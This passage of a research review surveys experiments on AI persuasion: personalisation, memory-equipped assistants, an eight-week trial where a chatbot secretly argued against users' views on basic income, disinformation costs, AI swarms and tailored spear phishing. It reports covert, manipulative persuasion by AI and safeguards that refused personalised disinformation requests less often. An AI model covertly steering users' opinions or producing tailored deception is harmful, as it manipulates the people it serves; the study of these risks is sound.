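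When limited to human speed and length, the AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans and AI no longer differed significantly.

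The restriction changed both speed and length, so it does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well than the total, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. In 71% of conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than those led by information.

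One possible explanation is that making many claims can replace knowing the person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims may make it likelier that people meet the argument they are most receptive to, though their data cannot separate this from other explanations. Suppose that one claim in ten would strike home with a given person, and that the persuader has no idea which. The chance that at least one of $n$ claims does so is

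$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

if the claims are independent. This is 10% for one claim, 72% for 12 and 98% for 37. A profile that pointed to the right argument would be a great help to somebody writing a short ad, but almost no help to a chatbot that has time to try 37.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised 21.3 pence more per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised 6.6 pence more. Information about what a donation achieves therefore changed behaviour too, at least when little money was at stake.

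Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In the earlier UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. All of these conversations were in writing, between strangers, and with paid participants, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than a debater.

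### A conversation adapts without a profile

A man might believe that the moon landings were staged because the flag in the photographs seems to wave. A leaflet might discuss rocket engines and never mention the flag. A chatbot that has no information about him beforehand can ask why he believes it, then explain that a rod held the flag out. If he says that the shadows still look wrong, it can address those too. This is personalisation as defined at the start, because the chatbot adapts its replies to information about him, even if an experimenter would put him in the "non-personalised" group.

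The best-known example is a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons, and the model tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months, according to the summary in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). The study didn't test whether personalisation caused the change, although it is often taken as evidence that personalisation works. As Yazan and colleagues point out, every conversation meant to persuade was personalised, so there was no generic version to compare it with. The believers might have changed their minds just as much after reading a long list of good evidence.

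It helps to separate two gains. Let $\bar Y_{\text{script}}$ be people's average opinion after a fixed series of messages that ignores their replies, $\bar Y_{\text{chat}}$ their average opinion after an ordinary conversation, and $\bar Y_{\text{chat+profile}}$ the average when the model also has a profile. Then

$$\bar Y_{\text{chat+profile}} - \bar Y_{\text{script}} = \underbrace{(\bar Y_{\text{chat+profile}} - \bar Y_{\text{chat}})}_{\text{gain from the profile}} + \underbrace{(\bar Y_{\text{chat}} - \bar Y_{\text{script}})}_{\text{gain from responding}}$$

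Salvi and colleagues estimated the gain from the profile, as did the experiments in *Science*, but neither measured the gain from responding to what the person said. The model's ability to respond may be part of the reason the profile added so little in the UK experiments. The most useful facts in the prompt were probably the person's opinion and the reasons for it, and people who talk about an issue for nine minutes are likely to mention both. Supplying them beforehand mainly meant that the model had them sooner.

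So these experiments measure only the value of extra data. The value of responding to what a person says is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a single 200-word message from the same model. The conversation moved people 2.94 points more with GPT-4o and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5. But a conversation also takes longer and contains more information. At 0.30 points per claim, ten extra claims would explain the difference with GPT-4o. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage for conversation in their smaller experiments.

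A proper test would compare an ordinary conversation with a fixed series of messages with the same length and number of claims. For example, each person in the fixed-message group could get the messages that the model had written for someone else on the same issue. If these worked nearly as well, the persuasive power of chatbots would come mostly from information. If they worked much worse, adaptation would matter a great deal, and experiments that vary only the profile would not have measured it.

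The argument about missing information in *Misinformation reloaded?* applies less to chatbots than to leaflets. A propagandist does not have to buy data about people's views if they will reveal those views to a chatbot. The difficulty is getting them to talk to it.

### Context, warmth and hidden signals

Some experiments from 2026 varied more specific parts of a conversation and asked people what they thought of the assistant. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 240 people with investing experience ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. In every conversation, it had the person's first ranking and the reasons for it, and responded to them. The experiment therefore tested what further information adds to a conversation that already adapts to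 the person.

The researchers varied style and context separately. For style, the model matched its writing to the person's personality, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts. For context, it tied each reply to the person's life and values. It might connect a company's prospects to the person's age, income or wish to own something that lasts. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

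With context, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. The researchers measured how far each person's ranking was from the model's by adding up the number of places by which each company's position differed, which gives a distance of 0, 2 or 4. On average, people moved 1.48 closer to the model's ranking with context and 0.98 closer without. Style had no significant effect on the rankings after correction for multiple tests.

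However, people also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and context made almost no difference to these ratings. The gap between the model's first and last choices widened by 27.6 points with context and 27.4 without it. Perhaps context decided the choice between companies that people already liked about equally. The experiment is still some of the better evidence that a profile can affect a choice, although the choice was hypothetical and age and income are plainly relevant to investing.

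Context had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the model or how intelligent, likeable or correct they found it. They noticed that it was tailoring its advice to them and felt more influenced by it, but it still swayed them. Asking people whether they trusted the model would therefore not have revealed its influence.

The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, with 407 people, used the same model and got nearly the opposite result. GPT-5.4 argued that experts had exaggerated the risks, and the researchers measured how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. Compared with a plain assistant, relating the arguments to a person's job or hobbies made the fall about 7 points smaller, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one, with a non-significant difference of 3.6 points in the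 plain one's favour.

Neither change affected trust or detectably changed what people decided. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Personalisation was not needed to get people to side with a chatbot against experts, at least on an invented subject they knew nothing about.

The two experiments used personal details differently. A person's age affects how long she can leave money invested, so it can be part of a reason for the choice, unlike a hobby in the flood-barrier experiment. References to people's backgrounds made the flood-barrier answers about 21 words longer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that these references diluted the arguments. Once they adjusted for length and readability, neither context nor warmth alone had a significant effect. But length and readability changed along with the personalisation,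 so the adjustment cannot show which of them was responsible.

A model could also respond to things that people do not say. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued aloud with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing virtual reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the model received these measurements and used them to choose its tone. In the first half of the session, when people did not know about this, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not.

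Opinions also moved, though by less. Over the whole session, people shifted 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale when the model had the measurements. They moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. After the researchers told people about the sensing, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions also shrank. People always learned about the sensing halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

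It is also unclear whether the heart rates mattered. When Wei and colleagues switched off the measurements, they also removed the instruction to work out how the person felt and adapt to it. With both, the model asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may have been more persuasive regardless of how the person felt. They did not compare this with conversations in which the model had the same instruction but received somebody else's heart rate.

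## Assistants that remember their users over days and weeks

Most experiments on tailored conversations gave people a few minutes with a chatbot they had never used before. Somebody who uses the same assistant for a year may tell it things she would not tell an unfamiliar one, and may come to trust it because its earlier answers were good. If an argument for a wealth tax fails in January, the assistant can try another when she asks for help with her tax return. Single-session experiments could therefore understate how much a familiar assistant can influence its users.

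Disclosure, trust and repetition are separate ways for an assistant to gain influence over a user, and any of them could fail. The assistant may learn a lot about the user without becoming much more persuasive, as the small effects of profiles suggest. The user may notice its mistakes and trust it less over time. The effects of many conversations may fade instead of adding up.

### Does a good record make an assistant more persuasive?

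Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested trust separately from the other two. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. The students saw the correct answer after each discussion. The researchers then measured how persuasive the model was in the fifth.

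Across the experiments with such feedback, people followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people could not tell from the conversations which model was helpful. The unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that was not significant.

People relied heavily on the model from the start and became more cautious only when they saw it was wrong. Single-session experiments may therefore already include much of the trust people give an assistant, although five conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use. Users can rarely check a political argument against a correct answer, so they would seldom get the feedback that protected the students.

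### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared the effects of repeated use and personalisation. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information about them. Another group's had summaries of their earlier conversations. A third group's had a description of them that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about their lives, hobbies and personality.

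The table shows the results in standard deviations. The "first day" columns compare each personalised group with the non-personalised group. The last two columns show how much faster or slower each personalised group changed per day.

| Outcome | Change per day, no personalisation | Memory, first day | Questionnaire, first day | Memory, extra change per day | Questionnaire, extra change per day |
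|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | −0.07 | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | −0.35 | −0.41 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

All three daily changes in the first column were significant. The only significant effects of personalisation were on advice: both first-day drops and the questionnaire group's faster rise afterwards. These standard deviations measure the variation left after allowing for each person's usual level, so they are not directly comparable with those in the persuasion experiments.

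Repeated use affected closeness much more than which group a user was in. Closeness ratings rose by about 0.6 points between the first and fifth days, while the three groups' averages for the whole week were within 0.06 points of each other.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. The memory group's drop on the first day cannot have come from remembered facts, because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it may have come from the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise its answers, which were already in place. The questionnaire group's disadvantage had roughly halved by the fifth day.

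Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more without their noticing. The groups reported similar levels of disclosure, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster in the memory group. That group averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations that narrowly missed significance.

In a task on the last day, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object. When the suggestions were plausible, people in the memory group accepted on average about half a suggestion more than people in the group without personalisation (0.17 standard deviations). They accepted no more of the impossible suggestions. The researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test and did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so the result needs repeating.

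The evidence about personalisation is stronger than the evidence about repeated use, because the researchers assigned only personalisation at random. Every participant had five sessions, and the topic changed each day, so later topics may simply have invited more intimate conversations. Participants also discussed advice they had been asked to seek, which differs from hearing an argument against something they believe.

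### Four weeks with and without a memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, longer trial, which recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. For half of them, the model had summaries of their previous conversations. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to joke, express emotion and show an interest in the user as a friend might.

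People noticed the memory, rating the model 83.6 out of 100 with it and 33.0 without it when asked whether the model seemed to remember their conversations. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, but it moved their view of the AI 3.0 points from "tool" towards "friend" and made AI systems seem 4.5 points more conscious.

The model's manner mattered more. Relationship-seeking models moved people's view of the assistant 14.5 points further towards "friend" than models that avoided relationships. They also made people 6.0 points sadder that the week's conversations had ended and 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. People thought these models remembered more about them, even when the models had no memory. A provider could therefore gain some of the social benefits of memory by making its assistant friendlier.

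The topic of conversation also affected disclosure. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal subjects, and half discussed UK policies. In the first week, the emotional group was 4.2 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than the policy group, and by the fourth week the gap was 9.3 points.

Participants' feeling that the AI understood them fell by about 1.7 points a week across all conditions, whereas closeness rose over the five days of the DeepMind trial. Differences in the models and questions may explain the contrast, but the novelty may also have worn off. It would be risky to assume that a week's increase in closeness would continue for a year.

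Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the AI to measure its influence on them, but left those results for a separate paper. The published results show how memory affected participants' relationship with the AI, but not whether it made the AI more persuasive.

### Coming back to the same subject

A persuader has an obvious reason to return to a subject, which is that the effect of one conversation fades. Suppose each conversation has an immediate effect $e$, and a share $r$ of any effect remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, the effect immediately after each one approaches

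$$e + re + r^2e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-r}$$

In the UK experiments with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If that share stayed constant and each conversation had an immediate effect of $e$, monthly conversations would eventually produce a total effect of $1.67e$ just after each conversation, falling to $0.67e$ before the next. Monthly repetition would mostly maintain the effect rather than keep increasing it. More frequent conversations would produce a larger effect, but this calculation assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. A user who has already rejected the best arguments would probably be harder to persuade.

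*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,080 conversations from 770 Italians, who each discussed one subject with the same model once a week for four weeks. Researchers can use the data to study how people's reported opinions developed. But everyone in the final dataset had four conversations, so without a comparison group that had only one, researchers cannot tell what the last three added.

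A returning assistant could also learn which arguments work on a particular person. In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a system that records which appeals succeeded with each customer and why, then uses the record in later conversations. They tested it on simulated car insurance buyers. Simulated users predicted individual preferences poorly in PRISM-X, so success with simulated buyers is little evidence that the system would persuade real customers.

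### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most realistic test of a persuasive assistant so far took place in the summer of 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They asked people who already used AI to bring a document from their usual assistant describing their preferences and instructions, so that the new one would start with some information about them.

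Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

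Most conversations used DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, but participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how far opinions moved in the direction the chatbot argued.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
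| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on the overall opinion measure was barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The 1-point change in support for the payment could easily have been due to chance, because its interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7.

### Why 40% never met the argument

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For users in all groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income.

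The chatbot had to wait for an opening to mention basic income. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Even then, the chatbot did not always mention basic income, because it had to avoid suspicion, and the system removed some closing paragraphs that raised the subject awkwardly. Basic income appeared in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

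That low rate does not fully explain why so many people missed it. The group averaged about 65 conversations per person. If each conversation had an independent 3.4% chance of mentioning basic income, the share who never saw a mention would be

$$(1-0.034)^{65} \approx 11\%$$

The actual share was 40%, so the mentions must have been concentrated among some users, presumably those who often talked about money and work. Someone who used the chatbot for recipes and holiday plans could have 65 conversations without a natural occasion for a mention.

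### Why the people it reached barely moved

Missing the argument accounts for only part of the small effect. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the covert instruction had no effect on anyone who never received such an argument, its average effect on those it reached was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

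This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark gives people much less information than a conversation devoted to the subject, and information persuaded people most in the UK experiments.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had last seen the argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was larger, at 0.10 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before they completed the final survey. These people were not a random subgroup, so the difference is only suggestive. But fading probably cannot explain the whole gap. If the open conversation's effect had fallen to 40% of its initial size after a month, it would still have been about 0.14, four times the average covert effect.

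An earlier test on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction to persuade can change users' opinions when the subject reliably comes up. The researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later, and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

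The trial found no clear sign that repetition or trust increased the effect. Weekly surveys did not show the effect growing over time. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The views of people who had trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those of others by 0.021, but the difference was not significant. These comparisons were too imprecise to rule out differences as large as the average effect.

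The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them than the control group did, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not trust it significantly less or send significantly fewer messages. The commercial harm therefore appeared in users' stated intentions rather than their behaviour.

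### What the field trial could not test

The trial did not estimate the gain from personalisation. People in all three groups could bring a profile from their usual assistant, and the researchers did not compare those whose chatbot used a profile with those whose chatbot had none.

The study also covered only one issue, basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, where people are harder to persuade. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on their platform, so an unobtrusive chatbot would have very few chances to discuss it.

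A determined company could be less restrained than the researchers, who told the chatbot to stay unobtrusive and changed only its system prompt. A company could also train a model to persuade. Most participants did not use Claude Sonnet 5, the more persuasive of the two models. In a separate test of open conversations about basic income, it moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2. Four weeks of familiarity is also short compared with the years that some people have used their assistants.

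Other features of the study made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and encouraged them to discuss economics. But participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more careful.

### Small effects and a billion users

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with single conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users have such conversations. A company that wanted a large effect would have to argue more openly, which would make it easier to catch. Simon (2026) had likewise argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard.

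The opposing case rests on scale. An assistant with a billion users would need to change the opinions of only 1% of them to affect ten million people. A shift of 1 percentage point from one candidate to another would change the gap between them by 2 points, which could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in such elections.

But the 1-point estimate is hard to apply to an election. The true effect might be zero, and the estimate concerns a policy on which people are relatively easy to move. It also combines people to whom the chatbot argued for basic income with people to whom it argued against it. A company pushing all its users in one direction would find that many already agreed. Only a third of the participants opposed basic income at the start, so a campaign for it would have had far fewer people to convert than the number of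 users suggests.

An effect this small would also be hard to find outside an experiment. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. Such an absence is good evidence against effects as large as 21 points across an electorate, but weak evidence against a shift of 1 point, which ordinary changes in opinion could easily hide. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly send chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political or one-sided. The auditors would not have to detect any change in how people vote.

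## What personalisation adds to the risk of disinformation

A company that runs an assistant already has its users' attention, but an outside propagandist has to win it. To persuade a region's voters of the false claim that a proposed wealth tax would apply to ordinary pensions, for example, the propagandist has to learn about the voters, write the lie, get it in front of them, hold their attention and change their minds. Language models have made the writing much easier and the learning somewhat easier, but they have helped less with the other steps.

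If the propagandist sends the lie to $N$ people, a share $s$ see it, a share $a$ of those pay attention, and a generic version persuades a share $e$ of the attentive readers, then

$$\text{people persuaded} = N \times s \times a \times (e + G)$$

where $G$ is the personalisation gain, here the extra share of readers persuaded. With a million people, of whom 20% see the message, 10% of those pay attention and 5% of those change their minds, a generic lie persuades 1,000 people. In the UK conversation experiments, personalisation made the effect about 5% larger, which here would add 50 people. Doubling the share who see the message would add 1,000.

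Personalisation might also raise $a$, because people may read a message about their own street more carefully. But El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant overall increase in engagement when they tailored ads on Meta's platforms.

### Learning about the voters

The data a campaign can get varies a lot between countries. A large US party can combine state voter files with bought records and canvassing results, while smaller parties often lack the money. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay point out that data on people's psychology and political views is harder to get than data on their age or address.

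Simon and Altay accept that models can guess some of what the records leave out, but they doubt that the richer data held by AI companies, such as memories of past chats, will become widely available to parties or malicious actors. An inferred trait is also of limited use without a way to contact the person. Someone who works out that an anonymous forum user is an anxious renter may be able to reach that user only by posting in the same forum.

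EU law also restricts targeting. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, lets political advertisers use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data themselves and gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political ads. It also forbids targeting people at least a year below voting age and profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than apply the rules. The rules mainly affect parties that campaign openly, because a foreign operation that posts from fake accounts is already hiding its identity and is unlikely to ask for consent.

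### Writing the lie

AI has cut costs most in writing. One person with a language model can produce a thousand versions of the pension story in an afternoon, in languages they do not speak. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) notes that language errors used to expose foreign operations, and that models help remove these errors.

Developers train models to refuse requests for disinformation, but the refusals have been unreliable. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) asked open and closed models for false news articles aimed at particular groups of readers. The safeguards did not work properly in most of the models, and requests for personalised articles triggered them less often than requests without personalisation. Newer commercial models may refuse more often, but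 a propagandist can use an open model instead.

Better writing may add little to disinformation. Simon and Altay argue that crude methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph, already work well enough on people who want to believe the story. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the overall balance towards misinformation, because people see so much more reliable news. That estimate covers all the information the public sees, and a propagandist who wants to move a few thousand votes in a close election doesn't need to shift the overall balance.

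### Getting anybody to read it

A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and AI has not given people more time to read. Simon, Altay and Mercier based their 2023 argument on this limit. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets and see little misinformation. A small, very active group consumes most of it, and its members tend to look for it because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. They can already find plenty, so additional misinformation should not greatly increase how much they read.

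Other researchers take the same view. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI lowers costs for bad actors rather than giving them a new capability, because distribution has always been the bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* revisits this argument in light of the 2024 elections.

By 2025, Simon and Altay had added evidence about repetition and about how campaigns behave. In one field experiment, 1.7 million persuadable US voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, but the ads hardly changed their behaviour. Campaigns around the world spend most of their money on ads targeted by a single criterion, such as gender. A Democratic-aligned group that reviewed the 2024 US campaigns found that staff mostly used AI for routine work such as drafting emails and planning events,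 even though they could have tried using it to personalise messages.

They also expect personalised messages to have trouble reaching their targets. A message has to arrive through an AI system, whose owner would have to allow it, or through an existing platform, where the sender pays to reach each audience and some cost more than others. People notice and dislike messages that seem too closely tailored to them, and such messages can make them think worse of a party they do not already support.

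In September 2026, after the experiments in which AI out-persuaded experts, Simon no longer doubted that models could persuade. He called persuasiveness the "easy" part and said the hard part was getting someone's attention. His conclusion still held, even though the evidence about models had changed greatly, because it had never depended much on how well they argue.

The argument is strongest when a stranger is trying to reach the general public in a rich democracy. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged in 2023 that most of their evidence came from such countries, and that they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. Simon and Altay add that AI content might have more influence on subjects where people can find little other information. A false story about a local election that no newspaper covers would compete with less information than one about a presidential election.

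### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both reaching and persuading people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first compared chatbots with videos in two experiments on 10,465 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In one experiment, some people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In the other experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues.

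Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of getting the same arguments to people outside an experiment. If a message costs $c$ per person reached and persuades a share $e$ of those people, the cost per persuaded voter is $c/e$. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, with and without an offer of $1 for talking to it, and estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. They compared these methods with YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. The second row of the table replaces their assumption about how well ads work with the median estimate from the experts they surveyed.

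| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad, Chen and colleagues' assumption | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| YouTube ad, median expert's estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

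The chatbot looks cheaper than the ad only because Chen and colleagues discounted the ad's effect and not the chatbot's. People watch an ad less carefully at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the ad's effect would survive outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1%, citing field experiments in which campaigns barely persuaded anyone, but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the median answer, the ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs roughly seven to ten times as much.

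They acknowledge that this may make the chatbot look better than it is, because the people who talked to it on Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those who came from Meta. "Persuaded voter" also overstates the result, since the experiment measured support for a policy on tuition fees, not how people voted.

Most of the cost of using a chatbot is recruitment. Each conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68, of which about 5 cents went on running the model and the rest on recruiting the participant. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing this ad to 130 million US adults would win about 57,000 votes, and that recruiting everyone on Prolific in the US would win 5,500.

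They conclude that ads are much easier to scale up, but this too depends on the 1% assumption. Under it, a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, or 0.05% of the people reached. The Meta ad for the chatbot would do almost as well, at about 0.04%. With the median expert's figure instead, the YouTube campaign would win 294,000 votes, and ads would have a clear advantage in scale as well as price.

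The same arithmetic gives a rough value for a profile. Chen and colleagues' chatbot adapted to what people said but had no information about them beforehand. If a profile made it 5% more persuasive, as in the UK experiments, the lowest price would fall from $48 to about $46. A propagandist who paid more than 12 cents per profile would lose money on it. A better model or a cheaper way of starting conversations would lower the price far more. If either halved the ratio of cost to effect, the price would fall to $24.

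### Ways round the bottleneck

Recruitment would be less of an obstacle if people came back, as they might to a chatbot they had formed a relationship with. Chen and colleagues paid $2.64 per person for recruitment through Meta ads and a first conversation. At 5 cents each, 19 more conversations would bring the total to $3.59, or 18 cents per conversation. A propagandist could talk about football and gardening in the first ten conversations and bring up the pension tax in the eleventh.

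In 2025, Simon and Altay compared chatbots with romantic partners to question whether a close relationship with a chatbot would make it more persuasive. Few relationships are closer than a romantic one, yet there is little evidence that partners argue each other into new political views. Couples tend to agree because people choose partners who already think as they do. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because couples who already agree have little to argue about and most are not trying to change each other's votes. A propagandist could choose people who disagree and return to the subject on purpose. So far, experiments lasting days or weeks have shown that people come to feel closer to AI assistants, but not that this closeness makes the assistants much more persuasive.

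A propagandist could also avoid paying for ads by running many AI accounts that work together. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that such accounts could join online communities, adapt to them and make a fringe opinion look like a common one. No single message would need to be very persuasive. If a woman sees 30 apparent neighbours worrying about their pensions, she may conclude that the story is true or at least that everybody is talking about it. AI reduces part of the cost of distribution here, because posting in a group is free and the main expense was paying people to write plausible replies all day.

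The accounts still have to attract an audience without the platform removing them. Simon and Altay note that platforms and researchers often detect large influence operations. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can count the operations that escaped detection, and accounts that each write differently are harder to link to each other than accounts that paste the same sentence.

A provider of a popular assistant has no such bottleneck, because hundreds of millions of people use it every week. Simon and Altay concede that they cannot rule out manipulation by the companies, whether for political reasons of their own or to please a government. They expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that a backlash would follow. The eight-week covert trial fits this view fairly well, since an unobtrusive chatbot hardly changed anyone's opinion. The trial also suggests that the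 greatest danger would come from a company that argues openly and does not fear the backlash, perhaps because the government supports it.

Fraud differs from political persuasion because a fraudster doesn't need many successes. Suppose someone sends 100,000 messages and deceives 10 people. Ten votes will almost never decide a national election, but a fraudster who takes $10,000 from each of ten victims makes $100,000. Fraudsters can therefore afford to spend much more on each target than political campaigners can.

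Personal details can also help fraudsters seem genuine. An email that mentions a woman's employer and the conference she attended last week gives her a reason to trust the sender, whatever her preferences are. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this with 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. When an AI system tailored emails using public information about the recipients, 54% clicked a link, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. Emails from human experts also achieved 54%. Some of the gap between tailored and generic emails may come from better writing, and people who click a link don't necessarily lose money. Even so, the gap is much larger than any gain that personalisation has produced in political opinion, so a small effect on votes doesn't imply that the effect on fraud is also small.

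### What influence operations have done with AI

Reports of "AI propaganda" often group together three kinds of content. Content is AI-made if a model produced it, targeted if the sender aimed it at a particular group, and personalised if the sender used information about the individual recipient. An AI-made video shown to every voter in Texas is only loosely targeted, and a letter that a person writes to one senator is personalised but not AI-made.

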